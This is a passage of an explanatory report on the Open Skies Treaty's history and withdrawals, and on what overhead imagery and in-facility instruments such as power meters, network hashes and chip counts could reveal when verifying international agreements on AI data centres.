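The flights were tested hardest in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. By Spitzer's count, Western states flew some twenty missions over the Russian side of the Ukrainian border between April and July. The Russian ministry counts 19 and says they "convincingly proved" that Russian forces had not massed there, contrary to what Ukrainian and Western politicians were claiming. Independent researchers cannot check this because they have no access to the images.

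The flights near the border then stopped, because unarmed aircraft cannot safely enter a war zone even where the treaty allows it. In June 2015 the American official Rose Gottemoeller said the United States had been unable to fly near either side of the border since a civilian airliner was shot down the previous year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies* (2015).

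### No established breach of a sensor limit

No one appears to have established publicly that a sensor recorded finer detail than its limit allowed on an observation flight. The best evidence is that neither the United States nor Russia accused the other of using too sharp a camera in their 2020 complaints, when each had every reason to list whatever violations it could. In its statements on leaving the treaty, the United States accused Russia of restricting flights. The Russian ministry replied by accusing the United States of five violations, concerning airfields, crew rest, flight distances over Hawaii, routes around the Aleutian Islands and flying heights.

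This record is weaker evidence that the inspections worked than it may seem. Most documents on how members carried out the treaty are open only to their own representatives, so members may have settled a sensor problem privately. Inspectors also couldn't see what a government did with its images at home. And governments had less reason to cheat as satellites improved. By 2019, a government that wanted images sharper than 30 centimetres would have done better to use a reconnaissance satellite than to hide a lens in an aircraft that foreign experts would inspect.

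American officials worried about Russia's digital cameras and twice delayed approving them, although the cameras met the resolution limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, the second delay, in 2018, held up flights planned for that year, but the deadlock over quotas had already stopped them.

Members also argued over pictures that were too coarse. Spitzer mentions disputes over rules that forced aircraft to fly high over Moscow, Chechnya, Norway and Canada, and Russia complained of similar rules in the United States. A camera certified for 1,785 metres resolves only about 60 centimetres from twice that height. An observed party could therefore make the resolution limit stricter by requiring aircraft to fly higher, much as the Soviet Union had proposed to do over its cities in 1990. Some of these rules were probably innocent, since countries control air traffic differently.

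### Disputes over territory

The quarrels that did the most damage were about where aircraft could fly.

| Place | Restriction | When |
|---|---|---|
| American islands in the Pacific and Atlantic | The United States had not arranged access | 2002 to 2016, but Hawaii opened in 2007 |
| Russia's border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia | Russia refused flights within 10 kilometres | From May 2010 |
| Georgia | Georgia refused all flights with Russian participation | From April 2012 |
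| Crimea | Russia offered access, but other members declined | From 2014 |
| Kaliningrad | Russia limited flights to 500 kilometres | From June 2014 |
| Hawaii | The United States limited flights to 900 kilometres | From January 2018 |

Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s, and Russia recognised them as independent states after its war with Georgia in August 2008. Russia therefore argued that the treaty's 10-kilometre rule for borders with non-members applied to both regions. Every other member considered the regions part of Georgia, which is also a member, so in their view the rule could not apply.

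Russia says the strips of land make up 0.02 per cent of its territory and that some cameras can photograph them from outside. Spitzer agrees that a panoramic camera flown high enough can see well beyond 10 kilometres. But a state that accepted Russia's reason for closing the strips would have implied that the two regions were countries. Other members also declined Russia's invitation to fly over Crimea, because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. As a result, nobody observed the naval base at Sevastopol, which Russia had offered to open.

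Georgia refused Russian flights in response to the closed strips. This led to the deadlock over quotas that prevented all the members from making their 2018 flights, though teams kept in practice with training flights. In April 2018 Russia lifted its restriction on the strips, on condition that Georgia admit Russian aircraft. Georgia did not, and a year later Russia turned away a flight by Sweden, Germany and the United States. The Russian ministry says flights resumed in 2019 because Russia chose not to request one over Georgia.

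#### Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad, a Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, mattered more militarily because Russia bases part of its Baltic fleet there, along with Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. Each flight from the airfield near Moscow could cover up to 5,500 kilometres, and Russia complained that some crews had used about 1,600 of them to cross Kaliningrad repeatedly. It said these flights were expensive and disrupted the region's only international airport. In June 2014 it limited each flight to 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

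The United States argued that no treaty rule allowed a separate limit within an airfield's maximum flight distance. Russia replied that a crew could still observe any point in the region and photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of it in one flight, compared with 2.7 per cent of Alaska.

Those percentages assume a high flight in clear weather. Kaliningrad covers about 15,100 square kilometres. An American panoramic camera flying at almost 11 kilometres could photograph a strip about 23 kilometres wide, and so cover roughly three quarters of the region in 500 kilometres. A crew flying at 1,500 metres to stay under cloud would photograph a strip about 3.5 kilometres wide, covering only 12 per cent of the region in 500 kilometres, or 37 per cent in 1,600 kilometres if no strips overlapped. In line with these figures, Spitzer thinks that a single 500-kilometre flight could cover the whole region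 only in rare conditions, but that in favourable weather it could photograph most military sites whose locations the crew already knew.

The limit therefore made it harder to search for something unexpected, but it did not close any particular base to observation or reduce the image resolution.

The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in June 2017. It then reduced the maximum length of flights over Hawaii, stopped waiving some air safety rules for observation flights and ended overnight stops at several airfields. Washington described these measures as legal and reversible, and meant them to push Russia back into compliance. Russia instead closed three airfields to American overnight stays and said the Hawaii limit should be at least 1,160 kilometres.

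In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, called the flight "very cooperative", but Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford pointed out that it was only "a very slightly longer flight". A later US compliance report supported Ford's view, finding that Russia had not changed its standing policy, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

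#### The refused flight over an exercise

In September 2019 the United States and Canada planned a two-part flight over Russia, with one part over a large military exercise called TSENTR. Russia approved the plan without changes, but on 20 September its air traffic controllers refused the second part, saying they could not keep the aircraft safe among so many military ones. Russia offered a later date, by which time the exercise in that area would have ended, and the observers declined.

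The treaty requires an observed party to raise such problems while the two sides agree the plan. Russia's concern for safety may have been sincere, but the refusal still hid the exercise. A picture at 30-centimetre resolution would have shown how many vehicles took part and where they were, so a state that wanted to hide this had to keep the aircraft away.

### The American reasons for leaving

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the US withdrawal on 21 May 2020. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (American Journal of International Law, 2020) quotes much of his statement. Most of his examples concerned access: the strips near Georgia, Kaliningrad, an airfield that Russia had designated in Crimea, and the refused flight over the exercise. In a remark reported by Good Morning America, Ford summed up the Russian position as permission to look at anything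 ["except for the things we don't wish you to see"].

Cost mattered too, at least to the treaty's opponents in Congress. Both American observation aircraft dated from the 1960s, and faults had cut several missions short. Jim Mattis, as defence secretary, wanted to match Russia's new aircraft, and Congress approved 222 million dollars for two replacements. NPR (2020) reported that Senator Tom Cotton welcomed the withdrawal partly because it would save "nearly a quarter-billion dollars". According to TRT World, administration officials told reporters that Russian violations were the main reason for leaving, but also said that satellites could supply the images faster and more cheaply.

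### The targeting charge

One of Pompeo's accusations did not concern access. Defense One (2020) reported him as saying that Moscow "appears to use Open Skies imagery" to help it target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons, and that Russia had "weaponized the Treaty". The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* says more cautiously that Russia "may use it for military targeting".

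The government published no evidence, and Ford told reporters he was not at liberty to explain the concern in detail. He conceded that such use was "not a violation per se" but called it deeply corrosive to trust. He evidently did not think the treaty's loose rule on how members may use the images was enough to make a legal case.

The charge is unproven but plausible. To plan a strike on a power station, an officer needs to know where the buildings are and which of them matter. Both are visible at a resolution of 30 centimetres, and Open Skies crews record the aircraft's position along with the pictures. A limit coarse enough to hide where a building is would have made the images useless for monitoring bases.

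Officials disagreed about how much the flights added to what Russia already knew. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's submarine missile programme, told Congress in 2016 that the information was "of only incremental value" on top of Russia's other intelligence. The Congressional Research Service reports that other military and intelligence officials feared that better cameras would help Russia make up for weaknesses in its satellites.

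Russia replied that the United States had itself insisted on opening every part of each member's territory. It added that American crews had photographed more than "parks and beaches" in Russia, including civilian infrastructure. The treaty offered no remedy because each side had an equal right to take such pictures, though Russia's reply does not refute the charge.

Alexandra Bell, a former State Department official, saw an advantage in the joint flights that Pompeo had overlooked. In an interview quoted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia Uses Open Skies Treaty to Identify Bombing Targets, U.S. Tells NATO*, she said the flights let the Americans see how Russia was watching U.S. infrastructure, and that they would lose that knowledge if Russia relied on satellites instead.

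### Whether satellites had made the treaty redundant

Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said that technology had left behind "wet film and antiquated aircraft" and that anyone could download commercial images in seconds. Critics said this contradicted the administration's claim that Russia used the flights to choose targets, because Russia would hardly have needed them if commercial images were as good. Since Russia could buy the same images, Billingslea's argument didn't allow the reply that the flights were redundant only for the United States, which has excellent satellites.

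He had a good case if sharpness is considered alone. In 2019 Spitzer described the treaty's 30-centimetre images as comparable to, but no better than, those of WorldView-3 and WorldView-4, then the most advanced commercial satellites. The Congressional Research Service called the treaty's cameras less precise than commercial satellites. The two judgements may differ because satellite companies state resolution as pixel size, while the treaty defines it by bar width.

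Aircraft also kept the advantage of flying under cloud, although the resolution limit restricted how low they could go. Canada and France had a camera arrangement certified for a minimum height of 1,210 metres and Russia had one for 1,130 metres, while the lowest American arrangement required 2,150 metres.

Aircraft were also cheaper than satellite images for a government that wanted to see many sites. One flight could photograph 30 to 50 military sites. Germany paid about 50,000 euros to rent the Swedish aircraft for a flight, or between 1,000 and 1,700 euros a site, not counting its own team's salaries. A single high-resolution satellite image ordered at short notice could cost several thousand dollars. These prices come from the German verification centre, which organised such flights, and exclude the cost of buying an aircraft.

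The Baltic states had neither reconnaissance satellites nor observation aircraft. The Pentagon offered to explore giving allies more American images after the withdrawal. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, pointed out that removing secret information from such images before sharing them takes time. He also expected Russia to dismiss commercial images as doctored or biased, which would have been harder to do with a jointly processed Open Skies image.

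So satellites had largely replaced the flights as a source of information for Washington. Estonia could use satellites instead of the flights only if someone else supplied the images and other governments believed them. If commercial satellites did match the treaty's cameras, the 30-centimetre limit, like the radar limit, had lost much of its protective value by 2020.

### The replies and the American exit

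Twelve European governments, including France, Germany and Italy, regretted the decision. They shared the American concerns about Russian compliance but called the treaty "functioning and useful". The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had repeatedly told Pompeo that the violations did not justify leaving. Sixteen former senior European military and defence officials urged the United States to reconsider and asked European states to stay in the treaty if it left.

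Former U.S. energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn warned that withdrawal would make it harder for the United States and its allies to monitor Russian forces (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on U.S. Withdrawal*). Four Democratic senators wrote that diplomacy had resolved earlier disputes, such as the one over Russia's limits on flights over Chechnya.

Congress had tried to slow a withdrawal with a 2019 law that required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving formal notice to the other treaty members. The administration skipped this step because it believed Congress could not restrict the president in this way. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. If the administration had notified Congress on the day of Pompeo's announcement and waited 120 days before giving formal notice, the six-month notice period would have ended in about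 March 2021, two months into the next presidential term.

### Russia's exit

The American exit left Russia with a worse deal. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but the remaining NATO members could still fly over Russia. They could also pass their pictures to the United States, which Russia demanded they not do. Russia had complained about sharing even before the exit. NATO members could pool pictures from dozens of flights over Russia every year, but they had no pictures of each other to give Russia because they do not fly over one another.

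Russia could have kept flying over American bases in Europe by staying in the treaty, and it said it was ready to remain if the United States came back. Joe Biden had called the American withdrawal "short-sighted" as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin. President Vladimir Putin signed the law on Russia's withdrawal on 7 June, to take effect six months later (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). The treaty's members therefore had no right to fly over Russian territory in the last weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

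### The treaty in 2026

The treaty remains in force among 32 members, but Russia was the country that most of them had wanted to observe. Twenty-eight of the members now belong to NATO. If those 28 still keep their agreement not to fly over one another, they can observe only Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, which is at war.

Bosnia and Herzegovina still receives flights. Its defence ministry announced a German flight for 18 to 22 May 2026, with representatives of Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary, according to Avaz (2026). Bosnian specialists were to inspect the sensors beforehand, and a Bosnian team was to fly on board. The aircraft was Germany's Airbus A319, bought with the range to fly far beyond the Urals.

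The ministry announced another flight for 7 to 11 September, as RTV Slon (2026) reported. Romania was to conduct it together with Spain, Portugal, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, using an An-30. Both times, the ministry told residents there was no reason for alarm.

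## What imagery at treaty resolution would show of an AI data centre

Governments used Open Skies flights mostly to look at large, fixed things, and an AI data centre is both large and fixed. The chips are indoors, but they turn electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes it is outside. Researchers already use commercial satellite images of this equipment to estimate how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI, a research institute with a public database of AI data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists have published guides to this work. Neither guide discusses the Open Skies Treaty, so any comparison between the guides' results and the treaty's limits is an inference.

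### What is visible from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can recognise in images with 50-centimetre pixels. The main halls are the largest buildings on the site and usually have flat, pale roofs. Backup generators appear beside them as rows of narrow boxes. The substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks like a grey yard full of metal frames, although in hot countries it may be indoors. A warehouse can be as big as a data hall, but it has trucks and loading bays around it.

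Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell a data centre from a factory or warehouse. For cooling equipment, Epoch AI prefers imagery with pixels of 30 centimetres or smaller, because its analysts want to count the fans on each unit.

The table compares some of these objects with the treaty's limits. The first row assumes a square building of 100,000 square metres, the announced size of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The 5.5-metre fan is from a Google site in Omaha, and the other widths are illustrative.

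| Object | Width | Camera bars of 30 cm | Infrared bars of 50 cm | Radar cells of 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | 316 m | 1,053 | 632 | 105 |
| Large cooling-tower fan | 5.5 m | 18 | 11 | 1.8 |
| Container-sized generator | 2.4 m | 8 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Medium cooling fan | 2 m | 6.7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Small chiller fan | 1 m | 3.3 | 2 | 0.3 |

The treaty's resolution limit, meant to hide the details of tanks, would hide almost nothing on the outside of a data centre. A treaty camera would show everything in the table, though the small fans might be difficult to count. To count them, an analyst must see the gaps between them, which may be narrower than 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists says small chiller fans are generally distinct only in images finer than 30 centimetres, and the treaty's limit is roughly equivalent to 30-centimetre pixels.

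Radar at 3 metres would show the buildings and perhaps rows of large equipment, but not individual fans. It could still follow construction through cloud and at night.

Construction is easy to follow even in much coarser images. Khazna, the company building the Ajman data centre, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A free satellite image from the previous day, with 10-metre pixels, showed the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but a sharper image from that month showed unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the steel was nearing completion only around August, though it acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

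Aerial photographs have also shown a data centre exceeding a limit. In spring 2025 a chartered flight photographed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. According to the Federation, the company had permits for only 15. After complaints it began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. This resembles an Open Skies inspection because people compared a photograph with an agreed number. But the permits limited turbines, which stand outdoors, while an agreement on AI would more likely limit chips or what they do.

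### From cooling units to chips

Epoch estimates a site's computing capacity in four steps:

1. An analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units.
2. A statistical model estimates how much heat each unit can remove, from the number and width of its fans and the ground it covers. Epoch built the model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. The analyst converts the total into IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling units also remove heat from lights and power supplies, so Epoch divides by a small overhead.
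4. The analyst divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network.

In symbols:

**IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**Number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip**

For example, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a September 2025 satellite image of SpaceXAI's second Memphis site showed 121 air-cooled chillers, which could support about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each.

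The power per chip has to come from another source. In an investor filing, SpaceX described the site's first cluster as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts per processor. Epoch takes this figure to cover only the servers and adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, giving 2.18 kilowatts. Dividing 200 megawatts by 2.18 kilowatts gives about 92,000 processors, 16 per cent fewer than the company reported. The builders may have added chillers between the September image and October, when Epoch thinks the cluster started.

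By June 2026, the filing and later images implied at least 440,000 processors. Epoch put the IT power at 946 megawatts, based mainly on the company's figures. The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts, and the power equipment about 900. At 2.15 kilowatts per processor, the average for the larger site, 850 megawatts would supply about 395,000 processors, 10 per cent below the company's number.

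Sites use different chips, so Epoch also converts each total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that together would have the same peak speed. By this measure, Colossus 2 had the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch believes that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the 850 megawatts inferred from cooling at Colossus 2, that means a range from about 610 to 1,190 megawatts, or from 280,000 to 550,000 processors. That difference of 270,000 processors is larger than the site's first two clusters combined, which had 220,000. The images could therefore confirm that Colossus 2 was among the largest AI sites in the world, but they could not show whether it complied with a limit of 400,000 processors.

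Some tests were more accurate than that range suggests. At the Omaha site, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 implied by the water flow stated in a permit. In comparisons with less direct evidence, the estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference value. However, Epoch adjusted its model using some of these reference values, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Equipment specifications indicate that estimates could be wrong by up to a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the units. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an analyst can count fans but cannot see how fast they are set to turn.

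Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause a larger error. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch's cooling model does not cover these buildings, but Epoch expects their design to become less practical as chips use more power.

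The type of chip matters even more, and overhead imagery cannot show it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2. An analyst who assumed the wrong chips could misestimate computing capacity by a factor of 2.5, even with a perfect measurement of the cooling. Epoch infers the chips from company statements, sales data and what was available when the building opened.

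Imagery also cannot show how full a building is, even at ten times the treaty's resolution. For a Horinger building still under construction, Epoch assumes that chips will fill about 76 per cent of the space, because that is the reported occupancy of racks (the frames that hold servers) in the surrounding district.

### What infrared could add

Analysts can estimate how much power a site could use from its cooling equipment, and an infrared image might show how much of that equipment is running. A working chiller gives off warm air, while an idle one should stay close to the temperature of its surroundings. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, a 2-metre fan would be four times as wide as the smallest bar the sensor could resolve, so an analyst could probably distinguish a running unit from an idle neighbour if the temperature difference were large enough. Epoch already uses thermal images from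 drones to judge when some sites start operating.

Aircraft could also offer their greatest advantage over commercial satellites in infrared. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists expects would show useful detail at data centres. At that resolution, an analyst might see that a row of chillers was warm, but would struggle to tell which small units were running. The treaty's limit is about seven times finer. Germany's thermal cameras are coarser than this limit, but would still produce sharper images than the satellite.

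Ordinary images sometimes reveal activity too. At Horinger, Epoch judged one building to be operating because moving cooling-tower fans had left coloured traces in a satellite image. A later image showed water vapour above some of the towers. The treaty's original black and white film would have recorded the vapour but not the colours.

None of this measures computing directly. If half the chillers are warm, the chips may be half idle, or the weather may be cool enough for half the chillers to handle a full load. To tell which, the analyst would need to know the air temperature and how the operator divides the load among the chillers.

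Timing is a bigger problem. An Open Skies aircraft would pass over a data centre in less than a minute, and the observed party would know its route a day ahead. An operator can stop a computing job from a keyboard and resume it from a saved copy after the aircraft has gone.

The delay would be small. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite a 54-day period in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Stopping such a run for two days would lengthen it by less than 4 per cent. An operator could also keep the chips warm with pointless calculations to make a declared workload look genuine. A few flights a year could not show what happened on the other days, however sharp their images were.

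### What no overhead image shows

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SpaceXAI, a competitor, still owned the chips. Epoch AI compared satellite images from February and June and noted no major changes except some solar panels beside the site. The change of user involved contracts and network access, which imagery cannot show.

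Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the programming software company Cursor share Colossus 2. For a site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI can say only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that one site may run many jobs at once for different users, and that a site's power capacity is not the same as the power it uses.

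An analyst also cannot tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and use them only to serve its models. Both uses need power and cooling, and DeepSeek could switch the chips to training without altering the building.

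Overhead cameras cannot capture the information an AI developer most wants to protect, with or without a resolution limit, because the model and its training data are files on the computers inside the building. Images taken before the roof goes on may show a few indoor details, such as foundations that can indicate how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. A finer camera could make that layout clearer, but it could not reveal what the machines will calculate.

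### Finding undeclared sites

A government that wanted to exceed a computing limit in secret would avoid building anything that looked like Colossus 2. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks. Its main proposals rely on devices attached to chips, security features inside the chips, and information from staff and intelligence agencies. It lists satellite images among several less robust supplements.

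Whether satellites can find a data centre depends largely on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would need only about six chillers of the capacity Epoch estimated for the first ones at Colossus 2, and six chillers could pass for the air conditioning of an ordinary large building.

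Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as less computing is needed to break an agreement, detecting hidden sites will fail before the other main safeguards do. Newly made chips could still be tracked, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and inspectors could still monitor each declared facility. They examine only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept this monitoring.

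Dividing the work among many buildings makes detection harder still. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, 5,000 H100s would need about 5 megawatts, half the size at which satellites reliably find data centres. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

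Researchers disagree about how much infrared would help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls it particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because so much heat is difficult to mask. It also lists ways to evade it, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Teague and colleagues examined the most extreme version of this idea, a data centre on the seabed with the capacity of 100,000 H100s. It would need 150 to 200 megawatts, yet they conclude that thermal images would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Images would be more useful during construction, because the project would need shipyards that make pressure vessels and some of the world's 20 to 30 ships able to lay power cables.

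Repairs would be a serious obstacle to running a data centre on the seabed. Meta's cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions during the Llama 3 run, about one every three hours, and technicians cannot easily replace a faulty cable underwater. Teague and colleagues therefore think a government would more likely hide a data centre underground or disguise it as another industrial building. A camera cannot see through soil or a factory roof, even if its resolution is finer than 30 centimetres.

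An Open Skies flight could go anywhere, but it would be a slow way to search. A 5,500-kilometre flight with a camera covering a 2.7-kilometre strip would photograph about 15,000 square kilometres. At that rate, photographing Texas once would take about 47 flights, more than the United States had to accept in a year. The American panoramic camera could cover the state in about six flights, but only from almost 11 kilometres up in clear weather.

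Analysts usually find data centres through written sources before they look at images. Epoch starts with announcements, news reports and building permits, then uses images to locate the site and follow its construction. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered only 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30 to 79 per cent. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch has not yet examined or considers too small to include, but a government could hide some chips among the large number not covered.

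### Whether a resolution limit would matter

The treaty's 30-centimetre limit would make almost no difference for photographs of a large, known data centre. It would allow nearly all the detail that Epoch uses, and sharper images would not resolve the largest remaining uncertainties, which concern the chips and their users. The limit would also protect little, because Epoch can already buy images of comparable sharpness. Epoch's public database includes seven high-resolution images of Horinger and five of Colossus 2.

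Under a coarser limit of 3 metres, an analyst could no longer count small fans and might have to estimate capacity from the size of the buildings and rows of equipment. But the observing party could still buy a sharper satellite image, so a government that wanted to keep the number of fans secret would have to put them under a roof or restrict the satellite companies as well.

The pictures both governments hold after a flight might still help settle an argument about whether a declared building exists or a promised expansion has stopped.

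Infrared is the exception because it could show how many chillers are running. A government may want to hide that, even if it does not mind revealing how many are installed, since anyone can count them. The treaty's 50-centimetre limit would give an aircraft much finer thermal images than commercial satellites now offer, so the two sides would have a reason to bargain over it. If thermal satellites improve as ordinary imaging satellites did, that reason will weaken too.

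## How data from inside an AI facility could be made coarser

Pictures from above can show roughly how much power an AI data centre could use, but not what its chips are doing. Instruments inside the building could show more, including more of what the owner wants to hide. Under the treaty's method, the two sides would agree on the finest detail each instrument may record.

No such agreement exists for AI. Researchers have proposed the instruments and tested some of them, mostly to find out how much detail inspectors need. The limits suggested here for each instrument go beyond those proposals. They are inferences, as are the worked example and the calibration procedure.

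### What each instrument could leave out

Measurements inside a facility can be coarse or fine in several ways. A power reading may cover a second or an hour, and one chip or a whole site. The meter may round it to the nearest watt or megawatt.

| Instrument | What it would check | What the parties could limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Whether power use fits the declared work | Time between readings, averaging period, rounding, number of machines behind each meter |
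| Network monitor | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Totals instead of single messages, time between totals, rounding |
| Chip count | How many chips a site holds | Rounding, number of chip categories, time between counts |
| Camera aimed at chips | Whether anyone adds or removes chips | Sharpness, time between pictures, field of view |
| Portal monitoring, a watch on everything that enters or leaves | Whether chips enter or leave the site | Number of categories of goods, smallest item examined, time between totals |

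For power, Baker and colleagues consider options ranging from one measurement for a whole data centre to one for each chip. Measuring the whole site reveals less and is cheaper, because a few standard electricity meters could cover it. Precise metering of single chips might require new server designs, with a sensor between each chip and its power supply. Chip-level readings have smaller errors, however, because inspectors do not have to estimate and subtract the power that cooling and other equipment uses.

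Adding together the power readings of many machines hides some activities better than others. Suppose the power of each of 10,000 chips varies by 100 watts. If the chips do unrelated work, most of the variations cancel and the total varies by only about 10 kilowatts. If they all work on one training run, their power rises and falls together and the total varies by 1 megawatt. A meter for the whole site could therefore hide what one customer's chips were doing and still show a large training run. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that, in a large cluster, rhythmic power changes from chips working separately should be small compared with those from training.

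Chatbots commonly send an answer one word fragment at a time, so a record of every network message would show when each customer received an answer and roughly how long it was. Hourly totals for the whole site would hide this, but inspectors would learn little from them about the work done there.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose giving inspectors only hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data; the same data always gives the same code, but nobody can work back from the code to the data. Inspectors could later choose some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors. If 0.1 per cent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding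 at least one. The proposal is an untested design. Unlike the treaty's method, it requires the operator to keep a full record instead of a blurred one.

Scher and Thiergart would limit the traffic itself. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's text answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code.

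Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors count the chips at a site and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Inspectors close enough to count chips might notice other things, so the parties could limit what inspectors report, for example to a total rounded to the nearest thousand. Counting all chips in a single category would be too coarse, since by Epoch AI's figures each processor at Colossus 2 has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If 1 per cent of a site's declared chips were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time.

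A camera aimed at the chips needs to show whether anyone adds or removes a server, which is about half a metre wide. Pictures with 5-centimetre pixels could show this without making labels or screens readable. One picture an hour would show an empty space in a rack, but could miss a server being swapped for one that looked the same. A bright indicator light smaller than a pixel might still be visible, like the white lines in the aerial picture of a sports field. If the light blinked with the chip's activity, taking pictures less often would protect the owner better than blurring them.

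Inspectors could also use portal monitoring at the site's doors, counting crates large enough to hold a server and ignoring everything smaller. But chips shipped without their servers fit into much smaller boxes, so the parties would have to either examine more deliveries or accept a less certain count.

### What power data reveal at different sampling rates

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell what work a chip was doing from measurements such as its power use if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors. Experiments in 2026 showed how much these measurements can reveal.

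In each step of training, many chips calculate and then exchange their results, and they use less power during the exchange. In the model that Kimpson and colleagues used, power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Power use also fluctuates when chips answer customers' requests, but in their model those fluctuations have no steady rhythm.

The team simulated a data centre's power use and tested whether a program could find the rhythm of a training run in five minutes of meter readings. They set the program to raise false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. With at least two readings a second, it detected nearly all training runs. With one reading a second it detected a third of them, and with one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

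The averaging period mattered as much. With 20 readings a second, each averaged over half a second, the program detected 94 per cent of the runs. With one-second averages, it detected only 32 per cent.

A one-second average that covers one period of calculation and one of exchange shows no swing, just as a 30-centimetre pixel turns 15-centimetre bars grey. The formula for a meter is:

**Share of the swing that remains = |sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|**

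Here f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the averaging period in seconds. At one cycle per second, a half-second average preserves 64 per cent of the swing, the same share as for 30-centimetre bars in 30-centimetre pixels. A one-second average preserves none of it. An hourly average preserves less than 0.01 per cent, so a swing of 30 megawatts would change the average by less than 3 kilowatts.

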